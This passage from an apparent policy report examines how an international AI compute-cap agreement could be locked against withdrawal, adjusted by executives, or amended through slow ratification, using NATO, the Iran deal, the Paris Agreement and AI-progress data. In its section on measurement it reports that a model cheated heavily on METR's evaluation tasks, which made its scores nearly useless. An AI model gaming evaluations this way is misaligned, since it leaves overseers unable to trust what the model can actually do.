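The participants preferred that a successful suit end in a declaration that the United States had never withdrawn, rather than an order against the president. The plaintiffs could then sue the State Department officials who handle notices and avoid a separate dispute over whether courts may order a president to act.

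*NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that President Trump said in April 2026 that he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO, but announced no withdrawal in his address to the nation that day. On 24 September, two members of the House, one from each party, introduced the NATO Shield Act. Raufoglu (2026) reports in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* that the act would end any withdrawal action after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and would speed up the congressional vote and court review. Senior officials told Raufoglu that Washington had "no plans" to abandon its allies. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

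### Staying in without complying

A president can undermine a treaty without withdrawing from it. One participant in the Brookings Institution session reported that European governments worry less about formal American withdrawal than about the United States leaving key posts empty, blocking exercises or obstructing a response to Russian aggression. An injunction against withdrawal would not prevent this, because the North Atlantic Treaty requires its members to take few affirmative steps.

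A compute cap is more concrete, since whether anyone has trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is a factual question. Even so, an administration hostile to the agreement could stop prosecuting violators, refuse entry to inspectors or adopt a convenient definition of a training run, and the legislature's veto over withdrawal would not apply to any of these actions.

A domestic statute banning oversized training runs might hold better than the veto. The Congressional Research Service expects existing laws about NATO to stay in force even if a president leaves the alliance, because presidents cannot repeal statutes. A training ban written as ordinary law would likewise survive withdrawal, and developers who broke it would risk prosecution by the next administration. The ban would need to lapse if a major rival left the agreement, or American companies could remain under a cap that no longer bound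 their competitors.

Section 1250A also forbids the president to suspend the treaty, or temporarily stop complying with it. This closes an obvious loophole for NATO, but the same rule in an AI agreement could block a lawful response to cheating. If another party secretly trained a model far above the cap, the president would have to give the committees 180 days' notice and win a vote before using any right to suspend under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention.

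One participant in the Brookings Institution session proposed treating suspension separately from termination. Under a rule modeled on the 30-day limit in the NATO Shield Act, the executive could suspend the agreement after a documented breach, but the suspension would end after 30 days unless the legislature approved it. However, 30 days is long enough to train a model above the cap, since ten thousand chips can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days and a larger cluster would pass it sooner. A president could suspend the agreement, let a company complete the run and resume compliance without a legislative vote. The law could instead permit only reversible responses during that period, such as refusing inspections or assembling hardware, and delay training above the cap until after the vote.

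### The climate convention

The United States ratified the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, with the Senate's consent. The Chinese news site 环球网 (Huanqiu) reported in *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026) that President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations in January 2026. The White House list included the convention. The convention allows a party to leave on one year's notice, and EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) that the US exit is due to take effect in 2027.

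Congress had passed no equivalent of Section 1250A for the climate convention, so the president could withdraw without defying a statute. The Senate had consented to joining, but that did not prevent a president from withdrawing alone. Its consent may have discouraged withdrawal for a while, since the first Trump administration left the Paris climate agreement and stayed in the convention. However, the convention also imposed few specific duties, so there was less reason to leave it.

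Ratification may, however, make it harder to return. President Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021 without a Senate vote because the United States had first joined it by executive action. Rejoining the convention might require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate again. Some participants in the Brookings Institution session thought a new president could rely on the Senate's original consent, but nobody has tested this for a treaty of this kind. One president could therefore leave an AI treaty by letter, and the next might need 67 Senate votes to rejoin it. The Senate could reduce this risk by authorising re-entry when it first consents.

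### Exit rules in China, Britain and the EU

Under China's 1990 treaty law, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on withdrawal as well as ratification. An agreement must go to the committee if, among other grounds, the parties have agreed that it needs ratification, so a foreign partner could insist on this route. But the partner would have no independent court to turn to if the committee followed the Communist Party leadership. The committee normally meets every two months and can approve a withdrawal quickly. The rule might still give other states some warning, since the leadership would have to put the decision to a formal vote.

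In Britain, ministers can generally leave treaties without asking Parliament. The Supreme Court found an exception in *Miller* (2017), a case brought after the referendum on leaving the EU. Parliament had made EU law a source of domestic law in 1972, and leaving would remove that source and the rights it gave people. The judges therefore held, by eight votes to three, that ministers needed an Act of Parliament before giving notice of withdrawal. Parliament passed one within two months.

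*Miller* has been cited at the Brookings Institution as the clearest example of a "mirror principle", under which leaving a treaty requires legislative input comparable to joining it. The decision is narrower than that, because it rested on the unusual place of EU law in the British legal system, and it would not automatically apply to a compute treaty. If Parliament merely banned large training runs, the ban would survive withdrawal, and ministers could argue that leaving the treaty changed nothing in domestic law. Parliament could write an explicit veto over withdrawal into the statute, and British courts would enforce it. The government could not object, as an American president could, that the power to withdraw belonged to it alone. But a government with a secure majority in the House of Commons could usually get the veto repealed.

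The EU's treaties have no explicit rule on leaving international agreements. When the EU left the Energy Charter Treaty, an investment agreement that critics accused of protecting fossil fuels, it followed the same procedure as for joining one. The European Parliament consented in April 2024 and the Council approved the exit in May. The exit took effect in June 2025, nearly two years after the Commission proposed it. Suspending an agreement is easier, because the Council can do so on a proposal from the Commission, without Parliament's consent. The EU thus already has something like the separation the Brookings participant wanted for NATO.

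The European Parliament can also go to court more easily than Congress, because it can challenge a Council decision before the EU's Court of Justice without proving an injury of its own. In 2014 the court annulled the Council's decision on an agreement with Mauritius because the Council had failed to keep Parliament properly informed, but the court left the decision's effects in place. If member states joined an AI treaty alongside the EU, each could also leave under its own constitution.

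| Party | Approval needed to leave | Who could enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None by settled rule; for NATO, two-thirds of the Senate or an Act | Possibly a chamber of Congress or an injured private party | The president's lawyers deny that Congress can restrict exit |
| China | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | No independent court | The committee follows the party leadership |
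| United Kingdom | Usually none; an Act where *Miller* applies or a statute demands it | Courts, including at a private person's request | A governing majority can change the statute |
| European Union | Council, with Parliament's consent in the Energy Charter case | European Parliament, before the Court of Justice | No explicit treaty rule on exit |

### If only one lock is real

Suppose the United States and China make a compute treaty, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. A working legislative veto over withdrawal cuts a state's chance of leaving to 3%. These numbers are invented, and they assume that each side decides independently. With no vetoes, the treaty has a 35% chance of lasting five years. This rises to 51% if one state has a veto and 74% if both do. Both states benefit from a single veto, but only one gives up some freedom to leave, so that state would reasonably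 ask for something in return, such as stronger inspection rights or a shorter notice period.

The independence assumption probably makes a one-sided lock look better than it is. A state that knows its partner cannot react quickly has less to fear if it cheats, particularly if the partner's legislature can also veto suspension. Open withdrawal would be less of a problem in a two-state treaty, because one state's departure ends the treaty for both. With three or more parties, the locked state would still have to observe the cap because of its obligations to the remaining parties, while the departing state could train whatever it liked. An exit veto should therefore lapse when a named rival gives notice of withdrawal.

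Each side may also doubt the other's lock. Chinese negotiators could point to the 2020 opinion and the Open Skies exit, and American negotiators could point to the party's control of the Standing Committee. If each side treats its own veto as a major concession and the other's as nearly worthless, the vetoes will add little to the bargain, even if both would have worked.

The treaty's withdrawal clause could require proof that the departing state's legislature had approved, so that the other parties could reject a notice sent by a president alone. Without such a clause, they would have to argue that the notice was invalid because it breached domestic law. The Brookings Institution participants discussed making this argument for NATO under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, but that article concerns a state's consent to join a treaty and is very hard to satisfy. They also cited the World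 Health Organization, which has maintained that the United States has not validly left because the American law on membership makes exit conditional on paying outstanding dues. This gives the organisation a legal argument but has not made the United States take part in its work.

### Legislatures that want to leave

An exit veto keeps a country in a treaty only if its legislature is more committed to the treaty than its executive. In 2025 this condition failed in five countries that belonged to the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. In March the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving because of the threat from Russia, and Finland's government announced a similar plan soon afterwards. By the end of June all five parliaments had voted to withdraw. The Finnish vote was 157 to 18 and the vote in the lower house of Poland's parliament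 was 413 to 15, so a two-thirds requirement would have made no difference.

In Iran, the legislature itself moved to restrict inspections, rather than just approving a government plan. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. On 25 June, parliament voted, with none against, to suspend cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The president put the law into effect on 2 July. Iran remained a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but inspectors now needed approval from its Supreme National Security Council. When the foreign minister agreed a procedure with the agency in September for resuming inspections, he had to work within that law. An AI treaty that relied on inspectors could fail in the same way after an attack on a data centre, even if every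 state remained a member.

The US Congress has also forced an exit. In 1986, it overrode President Reagan's veto to require the government to end a tax treaty and an air services agreement with apartheid South Africa. Two years later, the Office of Legal Counsel objected to a bill that would have required presidents to end agreements with countries supporting terrorism, arguing that only the president could decide to terminate them. On that view, Congress could not force a president to leave an AI treaty or to stay in it. If a court instead accepted that Congress can control exit, a frightened majority large enough to override a veto could end a treaty that the president wanted to save.

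## Agreements made and changed by executives alone

Governments can also leave their legislatures out of an agreement altogether. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts on 5 October. The two presidents promised to withdraw thousands of warheads, without a treaty or a vote. The START treaty on long-range weapons, which they had signed that July, did not enter into force until December 1994.

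An AI agreement would need this speed more than nuclear agreements did, because compute caps become outdated so quickly. A president who acts alone also does not need the votes of 67 senators. Only 48 senators voted for the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, although the United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. A sensible AI treaty could fail the same way after the other parties had spent years negotiating it.

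Executives may also need to keep the reason for a change secret. Suppose an American laboratory discovers a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual compute. A public debate about why the compute cap must fall tenfold would reveal to every developer that such a method exists. Officials could show their counterparts the evidence privately and announce only the new cap, though even that would be a clue.

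Executives can also correct mistakes easily. If the drafters define a training run so broadly that it covers weather forecasting, two foreign ministries can fix the wording by exchanging letters. A government that knows it can fix a bad term later may also accept stricter terms at the start.

### Binding agreements and political commitments

An executive agreement is as binding as a treaty. The president can base one on an Act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. A political commitment is a promise that the governments do not intend to be legally binding. Breaking it can damage a government's reputation or provoke retaliation, but it does not violate international law. Executive agreements and political commitments can look alike on paper, so to tell them apart, State Department lawyers consider whether the parties meant to be bound and whether the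 terms are specific enough to enforce.

| | Binding executive agreement | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|
| How the US makes it | Officials get the State Department's authorisation and identify a legal basis | The executive agrees a text, or simply makes matching statements |
| What Congress receives | The text and its legal basis, in a monthly report | The same, if the commitment could significantly affect foreign policy or a senior committee member asks for it |
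| How the parties change it | The executives agree an amendment within the original legal authority | The executives reach a new understanding |
| How the US ends it | The president gives whatever notice the agreement requires | The president stops observing it |

The monthly reports have been required since September 2023. Before then, the executive had to report only binding agreements and had 60 days to do so. Reporting gives Congress information but no vote. The law also exempts non-binding deals made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so an informal understanding about military AI could escape the requirement.

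A president's power to end an executive agreement without Congress is well established where the agreement rests on the president's own authority, but less settled where Congress approved it by statute. The larger limit for AI is that a president cannot make training a large model a crime under domestic law merely by promising another government to ban it. Unless an existing statute gives the executive enough power over developers, Congress must pass a law, and the executive agreement loses much of its advantage in speed.

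### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran, the United States, five other powers and the EU concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. In November 2015, the State Department told a member of Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and that nobody had signed it.

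Congress had insisted on a chance to block the deal, and a law of May 2015 gave it 60 days to review the text before the president could lift sanctions imposed by statute. On 10 September, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two short of the number needed. The deal survived with the support of 42 senators because it was a political commitment, whereas a treaty would have needed 67.

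A Joint Commission of the participants handled problems as they arose, mostly by consensus. For instance, it decided that uranium that Iran could not recover from waste would not count towards the 300-kilogram limit, and it let Iran keep some shielded chambers larger than the deal allowed. When Iran went slightly over its limit for heavy water in 2016, it shipped the excess abroad and the deal continued. None of this required a vote in any parliament. The commission kept its decisions confidential, which made adjustment easy but gave the deal's opponents another argument. When some details came out, critics in Washington called the decisions secret exemptions. The participants then had the International Atomic Energy Agency publish a set of the decisions in December 2016.

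President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. He gave no advance notice under the deal, which required none, and Congress did not vote. The United States reimposed sanctions in two stages, in August and November. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump objected to the deal's terms because they expired too soon for him and did not cover missiles.

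Iran kept to the limits for another year, apparently hoping that European governments could make up for the lost trade. It exceeded the 300-kilogram stockpile limit in July 2019 and the enrichment limit a few days later. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

### In and out of the Paris Agreement

The Paris climate agreement is a binding treaty, but President Obama joined it without the Senate's consent. The negotiators had made this possible by leaving each country's emissions target non-binding. On the last day of the talks, in December 2015, the American delegation noticed that the final draft said rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. It insisted on "should" because a new legal duty could have required that consent.

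| US decision | Date of decision | Date of legal effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama joins | 3 September 2016 | 4 November 2016 | 2 months |
| Trump announces exit | 1 June 2017 | 4 November 2020 | 41 months |
| Biden rejoins | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 | 30 days |
| Trump orders exit again | 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | 12 months |

The first exit took so long because a party could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect for it, and then had to wait another year. An executive agreement's exit clause can thus restrain a later president without legislative action. Before January 2026, the United States had been outside the agreement for only three and a half months since it first took effect.

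Trump said in June 2017 that the United States would stop carrying out the Paris Agreement that same day, more than three years before it legally left. Because the targets were non-binding, it was hard to call this a violation. Under a binding compute cap, a president who did the same would plainly be in breach, and the other parties could respond. The same exit clause would thus provide more protection in an AI agreement. But a three-year bar on leaving is far longer than Finke's four-month notice period, and would be much riskier if a rival stayed outside.

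The executive route also makes rejoining an agreement easy, since Biden needed only a letter. But repeated reversals make policy harder to rely on. A company planning a data centre, or a foreign government deciding whether to restrain its own companies, has to consider the next election as well as the current policy.

### The US-China arrangement of September 2026

Executives acting alone may move quickly, but nothing requires them to. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Later that year the two governments agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but *China US launch AI dialogue* describes a two-year freeze in formal talks on AI risk. In May 2026, after President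 Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The governments announced its terms only after President Xi's visit to Washington that September.

Both governments promised to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They issued separate statements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text referred to AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. By contrast, the two sides planned to sign a memorandum on military crisis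 communications, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

Separate statements in such general terms suggest a political commitment. It obliges neither side to limit a training run, admit an inspector or delay a release, and it is unclear whether either must report an accident. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what kind of notice the two sides would give each other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

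In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in July for a modest exchange of technical practices instead of an arms-control-style deal, with export controls kept off the agenda. Officials can hold such talks without first settling the disputes that would stall a treaty. But talks that leave those disputes unsettled provide little of the assurance a government would need before restraining its own developers.

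It is uncertain whether the round planned for November took place. In their statements, the United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans to share methods for testing models. A week later the talks were still pending, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

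Trump and Xi then met for about an hour on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails", but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also quotes him as saying they "didn't get into the definition". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent reported a more specific understanding, that a human must be involved before either country launches a major military operation. These reports describe a conversation between leaders and mention no separate session of the dialogue. Neither government has published a definition that would settle whether an hour-long summit on trade, energy and AI counts as the promised exchange.

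The military understanding shows how fast executives can add a commitment. It also shows how little they may leave their successors to work from, since an interview with a treasury secretary is a poor record of what two governments promised. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. This did not break the September arrangement, which does not cover chips.

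### American AI policy in 2026

At home, US officials have shown they can act on AI within days. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited a model's initial release at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

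The executive found a legal power to take a model off the market without waiting for Congress, which is encouraging for an international agreement. A government that had promised to stop a dangerous release could use the same power. It is less clear that export controls could stop a company from training a model entirely within the United States, since these laws mainly concern foreigners' access.

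A foreign government could not have predicted either the withdrawal or the return from the text of the order. If Washington had promised Beijing in early June to keep testing voluntary, the promise would have looked doubtful within weeks, and a promise on 12 June to keep such models off the market would have needed explaining on 1 July. Earlier rules were hardly more durable. President Biden's order on reporting large training runs lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

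### Can a promise last without legal protection?

In March 2015, during the nuclear talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" a deal made without Congress. The next president did withdraw from the deal. A sceptic might say that a rational government should give nothing for a promise that lasts only until an election.

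President Carter signed the SALT II arms control treaty in June 1979, but the Senate never approved it. Ronald Reagan campaigned against it, yet his administration mostly observed its limits for nearly six years, until November 1986. Supporters of this policy argued that the Soviet Union could add warheads faster than the United States if the limits lapsed. Each side could also count the other's missile launchers by satellite and respond if the other built more. Verification, reciprocity and a continuing shared interest kept the treaty working without ratification.

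Verification removes one reason to leave an agreement, the suspicion that the partner is already cheating. It does not stop a government that has changed its mind from leaving, as the Iran case shows. Some promises also lack verification. Bush and Gorbachev included no inspections in their 1991 pledges, and American officials later complained that Russia had not fully carried out its part. Silence on the AI incident channel could mean that no serious incident has happened or that one side has hidden one.

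Reciprocity depends on how much a government values future cooperation. In the first numerical example based on Rosendorff and Milner's model, the discount factor δ had to exceed 0.8. Now suppose that the government's partner has a chance q of leaving each year for unrelated domestic reasons. The condition becomes

δ(1 − q) > 0.8,

with each period now lasting a year. A government with δ = 0.9 will cooperate if q is 5%, because 0.9 × 0.95 is 0.855. If q is 20%, the left side falls to 0.72 and the government cheats. The prospect of a partner's exit can thus destroy cooperation before the partner has done anything. This gives an exit veto a value even in years when nobody wants to leave.

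Retaliation must also hurt the state that breaks the promise. The Iran deal had a mechanism for this called snapback. If a participant complained that Iran was violating the deal, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends on the Council could not block the sanctions. France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But the deal had nothing comparable for an American exit. Iran's only serious response was to enrich more uranium, which put Iran itself at risk of attack.

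A compute agreement between two AI powers would be more balanced, because each could answer a large training run with one of its own. However, Iran could reduce its uranium stockpile again if the United States returned to the nuclear deal, and the parties negotiated over that for several years, while a state that trains a forbidden model can keep using it after it resumes compliance. If its lead lets it develop the next model faster, the partner's retaliation may come too late to remove the gain.

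Shared interest is the best hope for the September arrangement, since an AI-assisted terrorist attack or a loss of control over AI could harm both countries. But each also wants to beat the other, which Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Both governments would like to receive early warnings through the incident channel, but the one that sends a warning may have to admit that its own developers lost control of a model, and may reveal what the model can do. Shared interest may therefore keep the channel open without ensuring that either government uses it when a warning is needed.

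## How long ratified amendments take, and how far AI moves meanwhile

If the United States and China want a firmer promise than an incident channel, they could put their compute cap in a treaty that their legislatures ratify. By default, the legislatures would have to ratify each new cap too. Under this procedure, called explicit acceptance, an amendment binds only after a set number of states ratify it or otherwise actively accept it. This keeps legislatures in control of every change, but the old cap becomes less restrictive as AI advances while they deliberate.

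### From proposal to binding rule

The Basel Convention, which controls international trade in hazardous waste, has a fairly typical amendment procedure, set out in its *Amendments*. Only a party may propose an amendment, and the secretariat must send the text to all parties at least six months before the conference that will consider it. The conference adopts the amendment by consensus or, as a last resort, by a three-fourths majority of the parties present and voting.

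Adopting an amendment does not bind any state to it. Each government must still ratify the amendment and deposit its acceptance with the UN Secretary-General. The amendment enters into force among the states that accepted it 90 days after three-fourths of the relevant parties have done so. A state that ratifies later is bound 90 days after its own deposit, and one that never ratifies keeps its old obligations.

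The two fixed waits add up to about nine months, even if every legislature ratifies on the day of the vote. The conference has met only about every two years, so a proposal that misses the six-month deadline may be delayed by another two years.

The number of ratifications required can matter as much as the speed of any one legislature. Suppose eight states each take a year on average to ratify, independently of one another, and any state that has not yet ratified has the same chance of doing so each month. The sixth ratification then arrives after 1.2 years on average, and the eighth after 2.7. With only two such states, the average wait for both is 1.5 years. An amendment that needs every state's ratification must wait for the slowest legislature. Requiring fewer shortens the wait but leaves some states under the old cap.

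### Five delays and their causes

The United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017) gives the dates for the Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, and its *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020) gives those for the Doha Amendment on greenhouse gas emissions. The Basel Ban prohibits rich countries from exporting hazardous waste to poorer ones. The remaining amendment extended a convention on protecting nuclear material.

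| Amendment | Adopted | Trigger | In force | Delay from adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kigali, main part | 15 October 2016 | 20 ratifications, but not before 2019 | 1 January 2019 | 2.2 years |
| Doha | 8 December 2012 | Three-fourths of parties (144) | 31 December 2020 | 8.1 years |
| Nuclear material | 8 July 2005 | Two-thirds of parties (102) | 8 May 2016 | 10.8 years |
| Basel Ban | 22 September 1995 | Three-fourths of the parties in 1995 (66) | 5 December 2019 | 24.2 years |
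| Kigali, trade with non-parties | 15 October 2016 | 70 ratifications, but not before 2033 | Not yet | At least 16.2 years |

The Kigali Amendment was quick because its drafters required only twenty ratifications. It reached that number within thirteen months and took effect more than a year later, on the start date set in its text. By then, 65 countries had ratified it, IISD (2019) reported. Its trade rules need 70 ratifications, only five more, so they are held back by a deliberately chosen start date rather than by a lack of ratifications.

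The Doha Amendment, which extended the Kyoto Protocol's emissions targets for developed countries to cover 2013 to 2020, took effect on the last day of that period. Under the 90-day rule, the deciding ratification had to arrive by 2 October 2020 for the amendment to take effect in time, and Nigeria's arrived that day. Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) reports that most of the countries that had not ratified were developing countries with no targets to meet. They had little reason to oppose the amendment or to spend parliamentary time on it. But the amendment needed ratification by a set share of all parties, so their inaction counted against it.

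The late date did less damage than it might have, because governments can carry out an amendment before it binds them. Japan, Russia and Canada had refused to take part in the new period, but the countries with targets had cut their emissions by 25.3% from 1990 levels by 2018, more than the required 18%. Two AI powers could similarly agree to apply a new cap provisionally while their legislatures considered it. But if one legislature then refused, the other side's developers would have held back for nothing.

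The nuclear amendment extended a convention on nuclear material in international transport to cover nuclear facilities and domestic use. States adopted it by consensus, so open opposition does not explain the wait. According to Mondaq, ratification was slow until the first Nuclear Security Summit, which suggests that the amendment lacked political attention until then. The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2015) lists 88 participating states in September 2015. Fourteen more had joined by April 2016, when Nicaragua became the 102nd, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016).

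The parties to the Basel Convention disagreed for years about how many ratifications the Basel Ban needed to take effect. The clause called for acceptance by three-fourths of the parties "who accepted them", which makes little sense if read literally. In 2004 UN lawyers advised counting three-fourths of the current membership. With 159 parties, this meant 120 ratifications, and each new member would raise the target by three-quarters of a ratification. A new member that also accepted the amendment would still bring it closer to taking effect, but one that did not would delay it.

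In 2011 the parties agreed to count only the states that had been members when they adopted the ban. Of those 87 states, 66 had to ratify. At one point after the decision, the Basel Action Network, a campaign group, counted 51 in its *Ban Ratification Deposit Box*. Croatia became the 66th in September 2019, when 97 countries in all had ratified. Under the lawyers' earlier method, 97 ratifications would not have been enough even for the membership of 2004.

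Agence Europe listed Canada, Japan, Australia and South Korea, all wealthy countries whose exports the ban would restrict, among those that had still not ratified the Ban Amendment. According to the Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment*, the ban binds only parties that have consented to it. An AI amendment could have the same defect. If any twenty ratifications were enough, a lower compute cap could enter into force without binding any state where companies train frontier models. The drafters could require ratification by named AI powers, but any one of them could then block the change.

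An average of these delays would be misleading. A list of completed cases leaves out amendments that never take effect, which makes ratification look faster than it is. The list is probably also biased in the other direction, because the Basel Ban and Doha amendments are well known partly for how long they took. Measuring from adoption also leaves out the time spent on negotiations. Some states had asked for the nuclear amendment in 1999, six years before the parties adopted it.

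A first AI agreement would probably have far fewer members than any of these treaties. For an agreement between the United States and China, the Senate committee's usual wait of a year or two is better evidence than the Basel Ban's 24 years. Two years is also close to Kigali's delay, so it is a reasonable estimate for a ratified amendment that goes fairly well. An amendment can take eight years when governments do not care enough to hurry.

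### How quickly AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It gives AI agents software tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model works alone. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

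METR (2026) estimated in January that the longest horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019. It estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

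Forecasters close to the data have underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting that January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours, or a working week. Within weeks METR had measured a model at about 12 hours. By March Cotra, who now works at METR, had concluded that the forecast was much too conservative. Progress has been near the top of the range Cotra thought likely.

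The doubling time is more reliable than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

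Cheating makes some measurements nearly useless. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated the same way. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if those runs were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. Long tasks are also scarce. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used until the autumn take people 16 hours or more.

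Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon also covers mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and models do worse on messier work that needs judgement.

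Epoch AI, a research group, instead combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high. At the earlier pace, a five-point rise would have taken about four months. The index can show whether progress is speeding up, but its points have no natural unit, so a treaty council could not convert a five-point rise directly into a new cap.

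Progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers during training. Other abilities may not have improved as fast. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI benchmark had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thought AI itself had probably caused much of this gain, though it had no decisive evidence.

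### What a delay does to a fixed cap

Neither task length nor a benchmark index shows directly how much a compute cap has loosened. For that, the drafters need to know how quickly algorithms improve. Let a be the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year. After T years, a fixed cap C allows effective compute of

C × aᵀ.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. To keep the cap as strict as it was at the start, the parties would have to lower it to C/aᵀ.

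The example of the two governments used 3 for a. The true value is uncertain because companies keep many training methods secret, so 2 and 5 are also worth trying.

If task length doubles every d months, it grows over the same T years by a factor of

2^(12T/d).

Two values of d show the range between METR's long-run rate of 196 days, or 6.4 months, and the recent 3.6 months.

| Delay | Effective compute, a = 2 | Effective compute, a = 3 | Effective compute, a = 5 | Task length, d = 6.4 | Task length, d = 3.6 |
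|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.06 times | 1.09 times | 1.14 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 16 months | 2.5 times | 4.3 times | 8.5 times | 5.6 times | 22 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | 9 times | 25 times | 13 times | 102 times |
| 8 years | 256 times | 6,561 times | 390,625 times | 31,000 times | 107 million times |

Officials might need 30 days to agree on a new figure for the cap by exchanging letters, and the cap's effect would barely change in that time. They would have to move quickly, since METR typically needs one to two weeks just to evaluate a model. An amendment that takes effect unless enough states object typically takes 16 months.

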